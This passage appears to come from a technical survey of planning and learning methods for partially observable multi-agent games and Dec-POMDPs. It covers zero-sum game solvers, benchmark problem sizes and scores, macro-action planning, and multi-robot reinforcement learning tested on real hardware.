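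Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies this rule separately at every history, weighting each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's play lead there. CFR+, Oskari Tammelin's 2014 variant, resets negative regrets to zero so that an action that did badly early on can quickly be played again. Successful poker programs use methods of this kind. Each round of the basic algorithm passes through the whole tree, which is impractical for very large trees.

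### Games in which only one player lacks information

If one player sees everything, that player can work out what the other believes, which avoids an infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs. In *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Horák and Bošanský (2016) study a game in which centrally controlled pursuers search a network for an evader who knows where they are. Both sides move at the same time, and a capture after τ rounds earns the pursuer γ^τ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Few real evaders know this much, but a policy that guarantees the pursuer a payoff against a fully informed evader guarantees at least that payoff against any other.

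The value of the game depends only on the pursuer's position and its belief about the evader's. If the pursuer's policy is fixed, the evader, who knows where she starts, can choose the best escape from each starting point separately. The pursuer's expected payoff is then an average over starting points, weighted by its belief, so it is linear in the belief. Horák and Bošanský prove that for any finite horizon, a finite set of policies includes an optimal one for every belief. The value is therefore the maximum of finitely many linear functions, as in a POMDP, although the policies may now randomise.

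Suppose both sides can move to any of three places in each round. A pursuer that chooses at random catches the evader with probability 1/3 each round, which gives an expected discounted reward of 0.75 with γ = 0.9. If the evader could see each move before replying, the pursuer would never catch her. The 2004 algorithm of Bernstein and colleagues would have to keep all 59,049 sequences of moves over ten rounds, because random play uses every one. Here a single linear function describes the policy, even when the game has no final round.

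Horák and Bošanský compute the value for t rounds from the value for t − 1 rounds, and prove that these values converge to the value of the endless game as t grows. Later solvers avoid computing the value at every belief by keeping a lower and an upper bound on it, as *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes. They build the lower bound from linear functions and the upper bound from known points, as FB-HSVI does.

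To tighten the bounds at a belief, the solver works out a one-round "stage game" twice, once with each bound as the value of later play. Using the lower bound gives a better policy for the pursuer, and so a new linear function. Using the upper bound gives a new, lower point. The solver then moves to a belief where the gap is still wide.

### When both players lack information

With private information on both sides, no single belief describes the situation. A planner can use the occupancy state, as Dibangoye and colleagues did for teams, but opponents will not tell each other their rules, so neither can calculate it during play. Delage and colleagues prove that the recursion still holds:

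Vₜ(ξ) = max over d₁ of min over d₂ of [ R(ξ, d₁, d₂) + Vₜ₊₁(ξ′) ]

Here d₁ and d₂ are the players' decision rules for the step, and ξ′ is the occupancy state that they lead to.

The recursion gives the right value, but combining the best rules for each step can produce a bad policy. Treat Matching Pennies as a two-step game in which player 1 picks first, and suppose player 1 picks heads with probability 2/5. In the resulting occupancy state, both of player 2's choices lose 0.2 on average, so always picking heads is optimal there. But it does badly as part of a complete policy, because player 1 could switch to heads at the first step and earn 2.

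Delage and colleagues avoid this by storing complete continuations instead of single rules. Their solver adapts heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), the method behind FB-HSVI. At each occupancy state it visits, a linear program finds the rule for one player that does best against the opponent's stored continuations. The program also gives a random mixture of those continuations and a limit on how much the opponent can lose by following it. At the first step there are no earlier moves to change, so the limit covers the whole game. In Matching Pennies, the mixture gives "heads" weight 2/5 and "tails" weight 3/5.

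The solver stops after finitely many iterations with a pair of policies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. To bound the value of occupancy states it has not visited, it uses a limit on how fast the value can change. For each unit of difference between two states, the value changes by at most half the number of remaining steps times the range of payoffs. With five steps of Matching Pennies left, this limit is 7.5, so two occupancy states whose probabilities differ by a total of 0.1 could have values 0.75 apart, although all five rounds together are worth only 1. With such loose bounds, the solver may need to visit an enormous number of states.

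In the experiments, each method had one hour to bring the gap between the two players' guarantees below 1% of the largest possible gap. The table gives the time taken, or the gap remaining after an hour:

| Game | Horizon | HSVI | Linear program on the tree | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 6 | 8 min | 2 s | 1 min |
| Adversarial Tiger | 4 | 2.6% | 8 s | 13 min |
| Radio channel | 4 | 4.4% | 3 s | 47 min |
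| Competitive Tiger | 4 | 4.8% | 14 min | no result |
| Recycling robots | 5 | 10.7% | no result | no result |

The radio channel and recycling robots problems are the familiar team problems, except that the second player now tries to lower the reward. The linear program was at least as fast as the other methods wherever it finished. HSVI was useful only when the tree was too large for the linear program, and in those cases it was far from its target.

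### A smaller linear program

HSVI is difficult partly because each update has to allow for every rule the opponent might use. By the fourth step of Adversarial Tiger, player 2 has 64 possible histories and therefore 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) deterministic rules. Delage and colleagues kept the program manageable by including only rules that the search had already encountered.

*ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2024) removes the need to list rules. If player 1's continuation is fixed, player 2 can choose its best reply for each of its histories separately, so the program needs constraints only for combinations of a history, an action, an observation and a stored value function. With ten stored policies for player 1 and 20 linear functions for each, the same example needs 51,200 constraints.

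Their solver uses point-based value iteration (PBVI), which updates the value function at a sample of occupancy states and adds more states over time. The error bound is proportional to δ, the greatest distance from any possible occupancy state to the nearest sampled one. For long horizons the bound is 2cδ/(1 − γ)², where c is the largest payoff in absolute value. With c = 2, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 40, although discounted totals in Matching Pennies only range from −10 to 20.

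The solver did much better than this bound suggests. At least one of its three versions finished horizon 10 in under an hour on four of five games. CFR+ ran out of memory by horizon 7 on four of the five.

The later paper *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) addresses unsafe policies differently, by having each player plan over an occupancy set. This set contains every occupancy state consistent with the player's own past rules, whatever the opponent did. In Matching Pennies, player 2's set contains one state for each probability with which player 1 might have picked heads, and "always heads" is not safe for the whole set. The reformulation exactly preserves the values and equilibria of the original game.

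The linear program still grows as the solver stores more policies, because it includes all of them at once. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, split it into two smaller programs. The planner first chooses player 1's rule, then player 2's reply. Player 2 replies to the probabilities in the rule, not to the action player 1 draws from them, so the players still move simultaneously in the actual game. Escudie et al. report lower exploitability than earlier solvers on established test games.

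### Improving one policy per player

In October 2026 the same researchers dropped the store of policies altogether. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, keep just one current policy for each player. One round of conservative policy iteration (CPI) works as follows:

1. Start from the initial occupancy state and apply both players' current rules, which gives one occupancy state for each step.
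2. Go back through these states from last to first. At each one, solve a linear program for each player to find the rule that guarantees the most against an ideal opponent, assuming that the player keeps its later rules.
3. Mix the new rule into the old one, and add a small chance of acting at random.
4. Compute what the mixed rule guarantees, for use at the previous step.

The random actions keep unlikely histories in the calculation, much as mixing keeps memory states in use in RS-CPI. Each linear program uses one value function for the player instead of one for every stored policy, which would divide the number of constraints by ten in the example above. The search also focuses on situations that the current policies lead to, while PBVI has to cover the whole space of occupancy states.

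Escudie and colleagues prove that the policies converge to equilibrium if the mixing weights shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/k in round k, the linear programs are accurate, and the search covers enough of the game. They do not show how many rounds this takes. The proof also relies on the opponent having a unique best response near the current policies. This fails at the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, where the opponent is indifferent between its two choices. Escudie and colleagues acknowledge that such points exist but argue that they cause no trouble in practice.

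The next table gives running time and exploitability on the same kinds of test games. The paper does not state the unit of time.

| Game | Horizon | CPI | PBVI (2025) | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 50 | 217; 0.00 | out of time | 718; 0.03 |
| Radio channel | 10 | 100; 0.01 | 637; 0.01 | 380; 0.02 |
| Radio channel | 100 | 1,920; 0.03 | out of time | 10,042; 0.20 |
| Recycling robots | 10 | 505; 0.07 | 3,232; 0.06 | 1,249; 0.15 |
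| Recycling robots | 100 | 4,180; 0.68 | out of time | 13,087; 2.00 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 7 | 248; 0.13 | 866; 0.10 | 459; 0.13 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 824; 0.24 | 956; 0.18 | 3,901; 0.30 |

HSVI reached horizon 5 in Matching Pennies and horizon 3 in the other games before running out of time.

CPI's main advantage is at long horizons, where PBVI fails and CFR+ is slower and produces policies that are easier to exploit. CPI's policies are still far from perfect. In the recycling problem, their exploitability is about 0.007 per step at both horizons, which adds up to 0.68 over 100 steps in a game whose value is about 4.9.

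PBVI found less exploitable policies than CPI for recycling robots and Adversarial Tiger at horizons 7 and 10, though it took longer. For recycling robots at horizon 5, it matched CPI's exploitability in less than half the time. Escudie and colleagues explain that Adversarial Tiger suits methods that cover more of the occupancy space.

The comparison with CFR+ depends partly on whether the time spent computing exploitability is counted. CPI computes exploitability as a by-product, while CFR+ needs a separate calculation, which the times in the table include. Without that calculation, CFR+ takes 556 units on ten-step Adversarial Tiger instead of 3,901. This is less than CPI's 824, although the CFR+ policies are still more exploitable. For the recycling robots at horizon 10, CFR+ takes 1,151 units even without the calculation, more than twice as long as CPI.

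Both methods also benefit greatly from working with groups of equivalent histories. When Escudie and colleagues turned off the kind of pruning that Dibangoye and colleagues used, CPI's time on five-step Adversarial Tiger rose from 82 to 2,082 units, and CFR+'s rose from 91 to 2,583. Such savings help explain why CFR+ reaches horizon 100 in this comparison after running out of memory at short horizons in the 2024 experiments. The comparison omits the linear program on the tree, which was the fastest method in Delage and colleagues' tests at short horizons.

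### Replacing the states with samples

All these solvers need exact probabilities for the hidden states, which generally can't be computed when states consist of continuous quantities such as positions. Becker and Sunberg estimate these probabilities with a particle filter. Each joint history in the tree has its own set of sampled states, or particles. When the players act, the planner simulates the next state of each particle and weights it by the probability that it would have produced the observations received. A player must use the same rule at all joint histories that look the same to that player.

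The particles depend on the joint history but not on how likely the players were to follow it, so the planner can build the tree before it knows either policy and then use CFR to find both. Becker and Sunberg use a variant of CFR that tries all of one player's actions but samples the opponent's actions and the random events, so the work per round grows with the square root of the number of joint histories.

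Becker and Sunberg prove that an equilibrium of the sampled game is probably close to an equilibrium of the original. This part of the result holds even when the players' rewards are not opposed. The error does not depend directly on the number of states, so the bound also covers continuous state spaces. However, they call the bound "extremely loose". With the 100 particles and five steps used in their experiment, it is informative only for errors above 3, in a game whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

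The experiment is a game of tag on a plane. Both players start at random points in a square with sides of 0.5. At each step they move in one of six directions and observe only the other's quadrant relative to themselves. The pursuer earns one point if it comes within 0.1 of the evader. After 1,000 rounds of CFR, both players' policies were highly random, though randomizing would have no benefit in a single-agent problem.

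Becker and Sunberg solved the game 100 times and estimated exploitability by having POMCP, a POMDP planner, search for the best reply. POMCP may miss the best reply, so the true exploitability could be higher than these estimates.

Sampling the states does not shorten the histories. By the fifth step of the tag game, each player has up to 331,776 possible histories, which makes about 10¹¹ pairs. Becker and Sunberg acknowledge that their method becomes intractable with many actions or long horizons, and it cannot yet replan during play.

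## How large the solved test problems are

Researchers mostly test team solvers on the same few small problems, which the website MASPlan collects. Five of them recur in the comparisons below, and each has only two agents. The oldest is Dec-Tiger, which Karabulut and Braun still use as a worked example in 2026.

Recycling robots is a scaled-down version of an office-cleaning task that Oliehoek and colleagues describe, in which a robot needs a partner to empty the large bins. In the small version, the state is only whether each robot's battery is high or low, and each robot sees only its own battery level. In the grid problem, two robots on a 2 × 2 grid earn a point for every step they spend in the same square, and each senses only whether there is a wall to its left or its right.

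In cooperative box pushing, two agents start at opposite sides of a small arena, each next to a small box. In the middle is a large box that they have to push together. An agent can turn left, turn right, move forward or stay, and its moves sometimes fail. It sees only what is directly in front of it: empty space, a wall, the other agent, a small box or the large one.

The Mars rovers move around another 2 × 2 grid, with one experiment in each square. Two squares need a single rover to take a sample, and two need both rovers to drill at once. Drilling in a square that needs a sample brings a large penalty, and repeating an experiment also loses points. Each rover sees which square it is in and whether the experiment there is finished, so it has eight possible observations. The 4 × 4 positions and the 2⁴ combinations of finished experiments give 256 states.

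| Problem | Agents | States | Actions per agent | Observations per agent | Joint policies at horizon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Recycling robots | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Meeting on a grid | 2 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Box pushing | 2 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ |
| Mars rovers | 2 | 256 | 6 | 8 | 3 × 10⁹¹⁰ |

### How far exact search gets

In 2007, exact solvers could handle two agents for about three steps, with at most three actions and three observations each, according to *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007). The paper's integer-programming method solved four-step Dec-Tiger in 72 seconds, while the only other solver that could solve it took a few hours.

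GMAA*-ICE, by Oliehoek and colleagues, later found optimal plans up to horizon 6 for Dec-Tiger, 70 for recycling robots, 6 for the grid problem and 4 for box pushing. In 2023, RS-MAA*, by Koops and colleagues, raised the horizon to 12 for Dec-Tiger and 1,500 for recycling robots.

Exact search reaches much longer horizons on recycling robots than on Dec-Tiger because the solver can merge more histories, even though the two problems have the same number of joint policies at every horizon. At the last of 20 steps, the two recycling robots have about 275 billion combinations of histories, but Oliehoek and colleagues found that merging left no more than four on average at any step. In Dec-Tiger, about 40 remained by the fifth step, and the number keeps growing.

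In 2024, Koops and colleagues ran RS-MAA* on longer horizons with 16 gigabytes of memory. It reached horizon 10 on box pushing and horizon 6 on the grid. Beyond those horizons, it ran out of memory even when computing its least demanding estimate. On the grid, few histories lead to the same belief, so the solver can rarely reuse an earlier result. The Mars rover problem has sixteen times as many states as the grid, yet RS-MAA* determined its value for horizon 9 in 43 seconds.

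Box-pushing has not been solved at horizon 10. Koops and colleagues used RS-MAA* to show that no plan earns more than 224.51, but the best plan they found earns 224.28.

Adding agents shortens the horizon over which a problem can be solved optimally. Oliehoek and colleagues tested a problem with a row of burning houses, where each agent is a firefighter who can reach only two of them. They found optimal plans for four steps with four agents, but for only two steps with five or six.

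Exact values also show how far an approximate solver falls short of the optimum. Oliehoek and colleagues compared their optima with a strong variant of memory-bounded dynamic programming that kept three trees per agent. It earned 53.04 in three-step box pushing, where the optimum is 66.08, and 2.32 in the five-step grid problem, where the optimum is 2.97.

### Scores and upper bounds at horizon 100

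The next table gives scores for plans of 100 steps, a horizon at which exact search has solved only the recycling robots problem. The scores for FB-HSVI and policy-finding A*, and the upper bounds, come from the 2024 paper by Koops and colleagues. The RS-CPI scores, with two memory states per agent, come from an April 2026 comparison in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*.

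| Problem | FB-HSVI | Policy-finding A* | RS-CPI | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 170.90 | 170.91 | 120.30 | 206.44 |
| Recycling robots | 308.78 | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.79 |
| Meeting on a grid | no result | 75.97 | no result | 97.56 |
| Box pushing | no result | 2,433.51 | 2,352.18 | 2,453.43 |
| Mars rovers | 249.92 | 234.06 | 252.63 | 265.73 |

On box pushing, the best policy found earns at least 99% of the optimum. Policy-finding A* reached this level in nine seconds in total with its fast settings, finding a policy worth 2,431.4. On Dec-Tiger, the guarantee is only 83%. These percentages depend on where a problem sets zero on its reward scale. Agents that act at random in Dec-Tiger lose about 4,622 points over 100 steps, so the best policy covers more than 99% of the distance from random play to the upper bound on the optimum.

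A gap between a policy's value and the upper bound can mean that the policy is poor or that the bound is loose. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 100, the evidence suggests that the bound is loose. The agents can repeat the optimal three-step plan, worth 5.19, and ignore what they heard in earlier rounds. This earns 10.38 over six steps, 15.57 over nine and 20.76 over twelve, the optimal values at those horizons. The average is 1.73 points per step, while the bound of 206.44 would allow 2.06. A team earns the best known score, 170.91, by repeating the three-step plan 32 times and finishing with the optimal four-step plan. A better long plan might still exist, but it would have to exploit something that doesn't help over twelve steps.

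At horizon 50, however, the solvers' policies earn less than a plan built from short-horizon solutions. Repeating the three-step plan 15 times and then following the optimal five-step plan, worth 7.03, earns 84.89, while FB-HSVI reached 80.66 and policy-finding A* reached 81.03. Koops and colleagues acknowledge that better policies exist if agents can use their last four observations, but their search misses the good ones because there are so many such policies.

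On the grid at horizon 50, policy-finding A* found a policy worth 37.46, against an upper bound of 47.21. Part of this gap comes from the policy, since GA-FSC, a genetic algorithm that evolves finite-state controllers, found one worth 40.49. The upper bound is also loose, because it is only slightly below the 48.81 that the robots could earn if they always saw the whole state.

### Comparing the three approximate solvers

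RS-CPI comes within about 3% of policy-finding A* on box pushing and has the highest score on Mars rovers. On Dec-Tiger, it matches the other two methods at horizons 6 and 9 but is 30% behind at horizon 100.

These scores come from several sets of experiments. Sinha and his co-authors took the scores for both rival solvers from the original papers. Koops and colleagues had copied the scores of FB-HSVI and GA-FSC because their code was unavailable. The scores are still comparable because they are for the same problems, but running times measured on different machines are not.

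Copying published results also carries over their mistakes. For ten-step box pushing, the published FB-HSVI results gave a policy value of 223.74 and an upper bound of 223.75, which would make that policy practically optimal. Policy-finding A* then found a policy worth 224.28, above that bound. Koops and colleagues note that some of the published FB-HSVI bounds must therefore be wrong.

### Policies without memory

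Sinha and his co-authors also ran RS-CPI with different numbers of memory states per agent. An agent with one memory state has no memory, so it acts only on its latest observation and the step number.

| Problem | Horizon | 1 memory state | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 20 | −31.77 | 27.63 | 31.58 | 30.69 |
| Dec-Tiger | 50 | −80.90 | 54.11 | 71.64 | 69.71 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | −123.01 | 120.30 | 145.14 | 152.04 |
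| Box pushing | 20 | 448.09 | 469.39 | 472.97 | 474.25 |
| Box pushing | 50 | 1,112.67 | 1,192.46 | 1,200.06 | 1,204.52 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 2,228.57 | 2,352.18 | 2,410.70 | 2,421.33 |
| Mars rovers | 20 | 50.47 | 52.36 | 50.59 | not run |
| Mars rovers | 50 | 126.43 | 126.34 | 127.24 | not run |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 252.63 | 251.95 | 253.93 | not run |

In their main comparison, Sinha and his co-authors give 252.63 as the Mars rover score for two memory states, but this table lists that score for one state and 251.95 for two. RS-CPI beats the other two solvers on this problem with either figure.

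An agent with more memory can always behave as if it had less, so the best available policy never gets worse as memory grows. Some scores fall anyway, as in Dec-Tiger at horizon 20 when memory grows from three states to four, because RS-CPI has stopped at a local optimum.

In Dec-Tiger, an agent without memory does badly because a single sound is too unreliable to act on. In box pushing, one glance is often enough. Sinha and his co-authors trace what happens when every move succeeds:

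1. Both agents see empty space and move forward.
2. Each now sees the other and turns towards the large box.
3. Both see the large box and push it together, which earns the large reward and resets the problem.

The rules also cover some failures. If the left agent's first move fails, it sees empty space again. Its rule for empty space at the second step is to turn left, so it faces its small box and pushes that instead. The agent doesn't need to remember the failed move, because it can choose each action from its current view and the step number. The step number helps because the same view calls for different actions at different times.

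Sinha and his co-authors call the memoryless policies for both large problems near-optimal. That description fits the Mars rovers problem, where the memoryless policy scores 95% of the upper bound at horizon 100, but it is generous for box pushing, where using four memory states raises the score by 193 points, or nearly 9%.

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Agents need memory least in the two problems with the most states and most in Dec-Tiger, which has only two states. The number of possible histories can also mislead. Koops and colleagues counted the sequences of three recent observations that a solver must tell apart when it plans ten steps. The Mars rover problem has 512 possible sequences, but only 34 remain after the solver drops impossible ones and merges equivalent ones. For box pushing the number falls from 125 to 30, while in Dec-Tiger all eight remain.

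Sinha and his co-authors conclude that the field needs harder test problems, which should have more states, actions and observations and require agents to remember more.

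## Robot teams and policies learned in simulation

Most of the solvers described so far start from a complete list of states, actions, observations and probabilities, which nobody can write for two robots carrying a table. Even IDPP, which handles millions of states, plans on grids and road maps where every move succeeds and every sensor reading is correct.

### What a physical team adds to the model

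| A physical team has | Planners assume | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous positions | A finite set of states | Value tables need an entry for every state |
| Camera or lidar observations | A short list of possible observations | Policy trees branch on every observation |
| Unknown physics | Known transition and observation probabilities | The planner cannot calculate the value of a policy |
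| Actions that take different lengths of time | All agents choose at the same moment | Robots that finish early have to wait for the others |
| Communication that sometimes fails | No messages at all, or free and instant ones | The team cannot count on pooling its observations and planning as one agent |

In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026), each robot receives 540 distance readings at a time from lidar, a laser scanner. Even if each reading could only be near or far, there would be 2⁵⁴⁰ possible observations, or about 4 × 10¹⁶². The Mars rovers have eight observations each, which was already too many for exact dynamic programming beyond two steps.

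According to *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026), robots that start in the same state and take the same actions may perceive different next states, because their actions are delayed and unsynchronized. A model with one set of transition probabilities per joint action can represent this only if its state includes the delays.

### Choosing among ready-made controllers

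Robots usually come with controllers for tasks such as driving to a point or picking up a box. Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2014), in *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty*, plan over these controllers instead of individual movements. They call each controller a macro-action and the resulting model a MacDec-POMDP. A macro-action consists of:

- the histories after which the agent may start it;
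- a policy that selects ordinary actions while it runs;
- the probability that it stops, given what the agent has done and observed.

Each agent also has a higher-level policy, which picks its next macro-action based on the ones it has completed and what it has observed. One robot can choose a new macro-action while another is still driving. The underlying Dec-POMDP does not change, so the planner can still calculate a joint policy's value from the ordinary actions it leads to.

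Macro-actions, which last many steps, make the plans much shorter. Suppose a mission lasts 100 steps, and at each step an agent chooses among three actions and receives one of two observations. Its policy tree has about 10³⁰ nodes. If each choice is instead a macro-action lasting 20 steps, the agent decides only five times and the tree has 31 nodes. That still leaves about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible trees, so Amato and his co-authors adapted memory-bounded dynamic programming to macro-actions. Their trees branch on the ways a macro-action can end, and the starting conditions rule out many continuations, such as dropping a box when the robot isn't holding one.

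The best such plan is the best only among sequences of the supplied controllers, and a plan built from ordinary actions might do better. Adding every ordinary action to the set of controllers would remove this limitation but bring back the original problem.

The experiments used up to three small wheeled robots, iRobot Creates, to fetch boxes from two depots in a model warehouse. A large box needs two robots to push it. The robots know where the depots are but not what is in them, and they can see one another only within about a metre. With three robots the problem has about 1.26 billion states, but each robot has at most eleven macro-actions. The planner computed the policies beforehand, starting from a hand-written heuristic.

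In one version, two robots had no way to communicate. Each went to a different depot, and the one that found a large box waited beside it. The other delivered a small box, returned to check the depots and then helped with the large box. In another version, three robots could send either of two signals at close range. The planner had to decide what the signals meant, and it used one to ask for help in the first depot. A third version replaced the signals with coloured lights, which the researchers simulated in software. Amato and colleagues show one run of each version, without success rates or a comparison with another planner. The experiments therefore show that the plans work on real robots, but not how reliably or how well.

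This method still needs a full discrete model of how the robots move. Omidshafiei, Agha-mohammadi and colleagues (2015), in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes using Belief Space Macro-actions*, avoid that by building the macro-actions in continuous space:

1. Choose a set of points in space. For each one, design a controller that steers a nearby robot there while a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking position with noisy sensors, keeps the robot's uncertainty about its position within a known range.
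2. Connect neighbouring points into a graph. Simulate each connection to find how long it takes, what it earns and how often the robot hits something.
3. Run dynamic programming on the graph. This gives a macro-action such as "go to base 1", with its expected duration, value and chance of success from every point.

The team-level planner needs only these results and a few facts about the surroundings, such as whether a package is waiting. Its model is a Dec-POSMDP, where the S stands for "semi" and means that actions can differ in length.

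The test problem was a simulated delivery service with two quadcopters and a truck. The quadcopters collect packages from two bases and must lift large ones together. They are not allowed to fly to one of the three destinations, so they have to meet the truck and hand over packages for that destination. There are about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ possible policies. The planner samples policies at random, keeps the choices that the best ones have in common, and resamples the rest. After 1,000 rounds, it had a policy with a value of 4.53, compared with 2.07 for purely random sampling. In 250 simulated missions, the better policy delivered up to nine packages per mission, while the other almost never delivered more than two.

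Random sampling is a weak baseline, though, and the optimum for this problem is unknown. A longer version of the work appeared in a robotics journal as *Decentralized control of multi-robot partially observable Markov decision processes* (2017).

Observations can be condensed just as actions can. *Semantic-level Decentralized Multi-Robot Decision-Making using Probabilistic Macro-Observations* (2017) turns a stream of sensor readings into a single answer to a question like "Am I in an office?" The planner can then use macro-actions that depend on these answers, such as tracking an object until the robot is 95% sure what it is.

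### Centralized training with decentralized execution

Someone has to supply the controllers or the models behind them. Multi-agent reinforcement learning instead finds policies by trial and error, and it can map raw sensor readings directly to movements. (Some researchers combine the approaches, as in *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022), where the choice among macro-actions is what the robots learn.)

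Most of the recent robot teams discussed here use centralized training with decentralized execution, the learning counterpart of the centralized planning that Nair and colleagues described. The standard algorithm is MAPPO, which we compared earlier with IDPP. It trains an actor network that chooses a robot's actions and a shared critic network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation.

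*DeReCo* (Shibata, Sota and colleagues, 2026) trains two mobile robots with arms to lift an object together. During training, the critic receives both robots' observations and the object's shape, mass and friction. The finished actor receives only 27 numbers from its own robot, including its arm angles, the object's position relative to its gripper and coarse force readings from its fingers. It receives nothing about the other robot's grip.

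Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current actors in many copies of a simulator, with some randomness in their actions.
2. Train the critic to predict the rewards that followed each situation.
3. Compare what followed each action with the critic's prediction. The difference is the action's advantage.
4. Adjust the actors so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely, with a cap on how far they can change in one round.

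The critic needs the extra information because each robot's surroundings keep changing as its partner learns. If the object falls because the partner let go, a critic with information about both robots can distinguish this from a mistake by the first robot. The robots don't need the critic after training, so the extra information doesn't have to be available in the real world.

The algorithm needs no table of probabilities because these steps use only the one next state that the simulator produces, whereas a planner's backup sums over every possible next state, weighted by its probability. A physics engine can compute the simulator's next state for continuous positions and lidar scans. Someone still has to build the engine and choose realistic masses and friction. Shibata and co-authors vary both at random during training so that the policy does not depend on one particular value of either.

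Not all robot teams use decentralized execution. *Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) proposes a fully centralized policy for four-legged robots that carry an object together, and uses MAPPO as the decentralized comparison. A centralized policy avoids the problem of private information only while the link between the robots works.

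### What learning gives up

The critic estimates the return of the current actors, and its estimate may be too high or too low. Unlike the QMDP value, this estimate is not an upper bound on the optimal value, so training does not show how much better another policy could be.

The actors also improve by small changes, so, like JESP, they can get stuck at a poor local optimum. They may not reach even a local optimum, because the networks only approximate the values and learn them from limited samples.

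In the smallest road network tested by You and colleagues, MAPPO scored 12% below the model-based solver Inf-JESP. Independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns the value of its own actions with no shared critic, beat MAPPO on most of the problems. With eight uncertain roads on the 4 × 4 network, it scored 696, compared with 543 for MAPPO and 868 for IDPP. Both learners usually completed the task, but MAPPO tended to take longer routes, which lowers a discounted score.

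The standard Dec-POMDP test problems allow a similar check of learned policies against a solver. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) lists the scores of the solver FB-HSVI for reference alongside those of two reinforcement learning methods on problems such as Dec-Tiger, box pushing and Mars rovers. No solver can provide such a reference for a factory floor, so robot studies mostly compare learned policies with each other.

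### Trials on real robots

Simulators only approximate physics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between simulation and the real world as many smaller gaps, each caused by a mechanism that the simulation fails to reproduce. How much a policy's performance drops on hardware depends on which of these gaps matter for the task.

The lifting experiment of Shibata and colleagues is a clear example. The robots cannot measure an object's mass, friction or shape, so the researchers trained in two phases. The actors first learned with these properties as an input. A network with memory then learned to infer a summary of the properties from what each robot observes while handling the object, and the actors continued training with that summary instead. The table gives the share of successful lifts, where success means that the object ends up within 10 centimetres of its target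 position:

| Method | Simulation, familiar objects | Simulation, new objects | Real robots, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeReCo, two-phase training | 91% | 80% | 9 of 10 |
| MAPPO, critic knows the object | 82% | 68% | 0 of 10 |
| MAPPO, no object information | 70% | 58% | not tested |
| MAPPO, actors also know the object | 91% | 45% | not possible |

The last method did badly on new objects partly because the shape code it relies on has no correct value for them, so the researchers supplied a random one.

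On the real robots, the baseline gripped and lifted the object every time but never got it to the target. If its true success rate had still been 68%, the probability of ten failures in a row would have been about one in 90,000, so the drop is real. DeReCo showed no drop, but with only ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. Its average error was 9 centimetres, close to the 10-centimetre limit, and its one failure missed by 11, so a slightly stricter limit could have changed the result considerably.

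In a factory experiment by Abdalwhab and colleagues, two robots collect finished parts from two machines and take them to a drop-off area in a 6 × 6 metre arena. Their new method, FMAPPO, processes the lidar readings separately before combining them with information about the task. In simulation, where the machines can produce at most four parts per episode, robots using FMAPPO delivered 3.34 parts on average, compared with 2.77 for the group's earlier method and 1.62 for plain MAPPO.

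The researchers then ran the policy on two real robots without further training, in one-minute runs, four with one layout and three with another. The robots collected and delivered parts in both layouts, though with their arms switched off and a laptop simulating the machines. The researchers did not run any baseline on the robots.

The trials showed that sending commands too fast can make the robots perform worse, an effect the simulation had missed. The policy was trained at 20 commands per second. In simulation, faster commands shortened the robots' paths and helped them avoid collisions. In the first layout, the real robots moved more parts at 40 commands per second than at 20, but fewer at higher rates, and at 120 a robot brushed against a box. The lidar delivers only about 34 scans per second, so a faster policy repeatedly acts on the same scan, and the real system adds delays that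 the simulator leaves out.

*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) measures the loss more directly, for vehicles that learned to share a road. Over 27 runs in each setting, the vehicles collided with each other 0.37 times per 100 metres in the training simulator, 2.10 times in a more realistic simulation of the lab and 4.49 times in the lab itself. The first increase may have little to do with physics, because the training simulator applies the policy's commands directly while the other two settings pass them through a separate controller. The second increase, about twofold, is a better estimate of the effect of hardware, but it is still rough because the standard deviation in the lab was larger than the average.

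Policies can also succeed more often on hardware than in simulation. In *MIMIC-D* (2025), two robot arms learned from 16 demonstrations to lift a basket past an obstacle, and succeeded in 19 of 20 real trials. The success rate was lower in simulation, where the arms lifted a rigid pot instead of a slightly flexible basket, and even slight wobbling could make them drop the pot.

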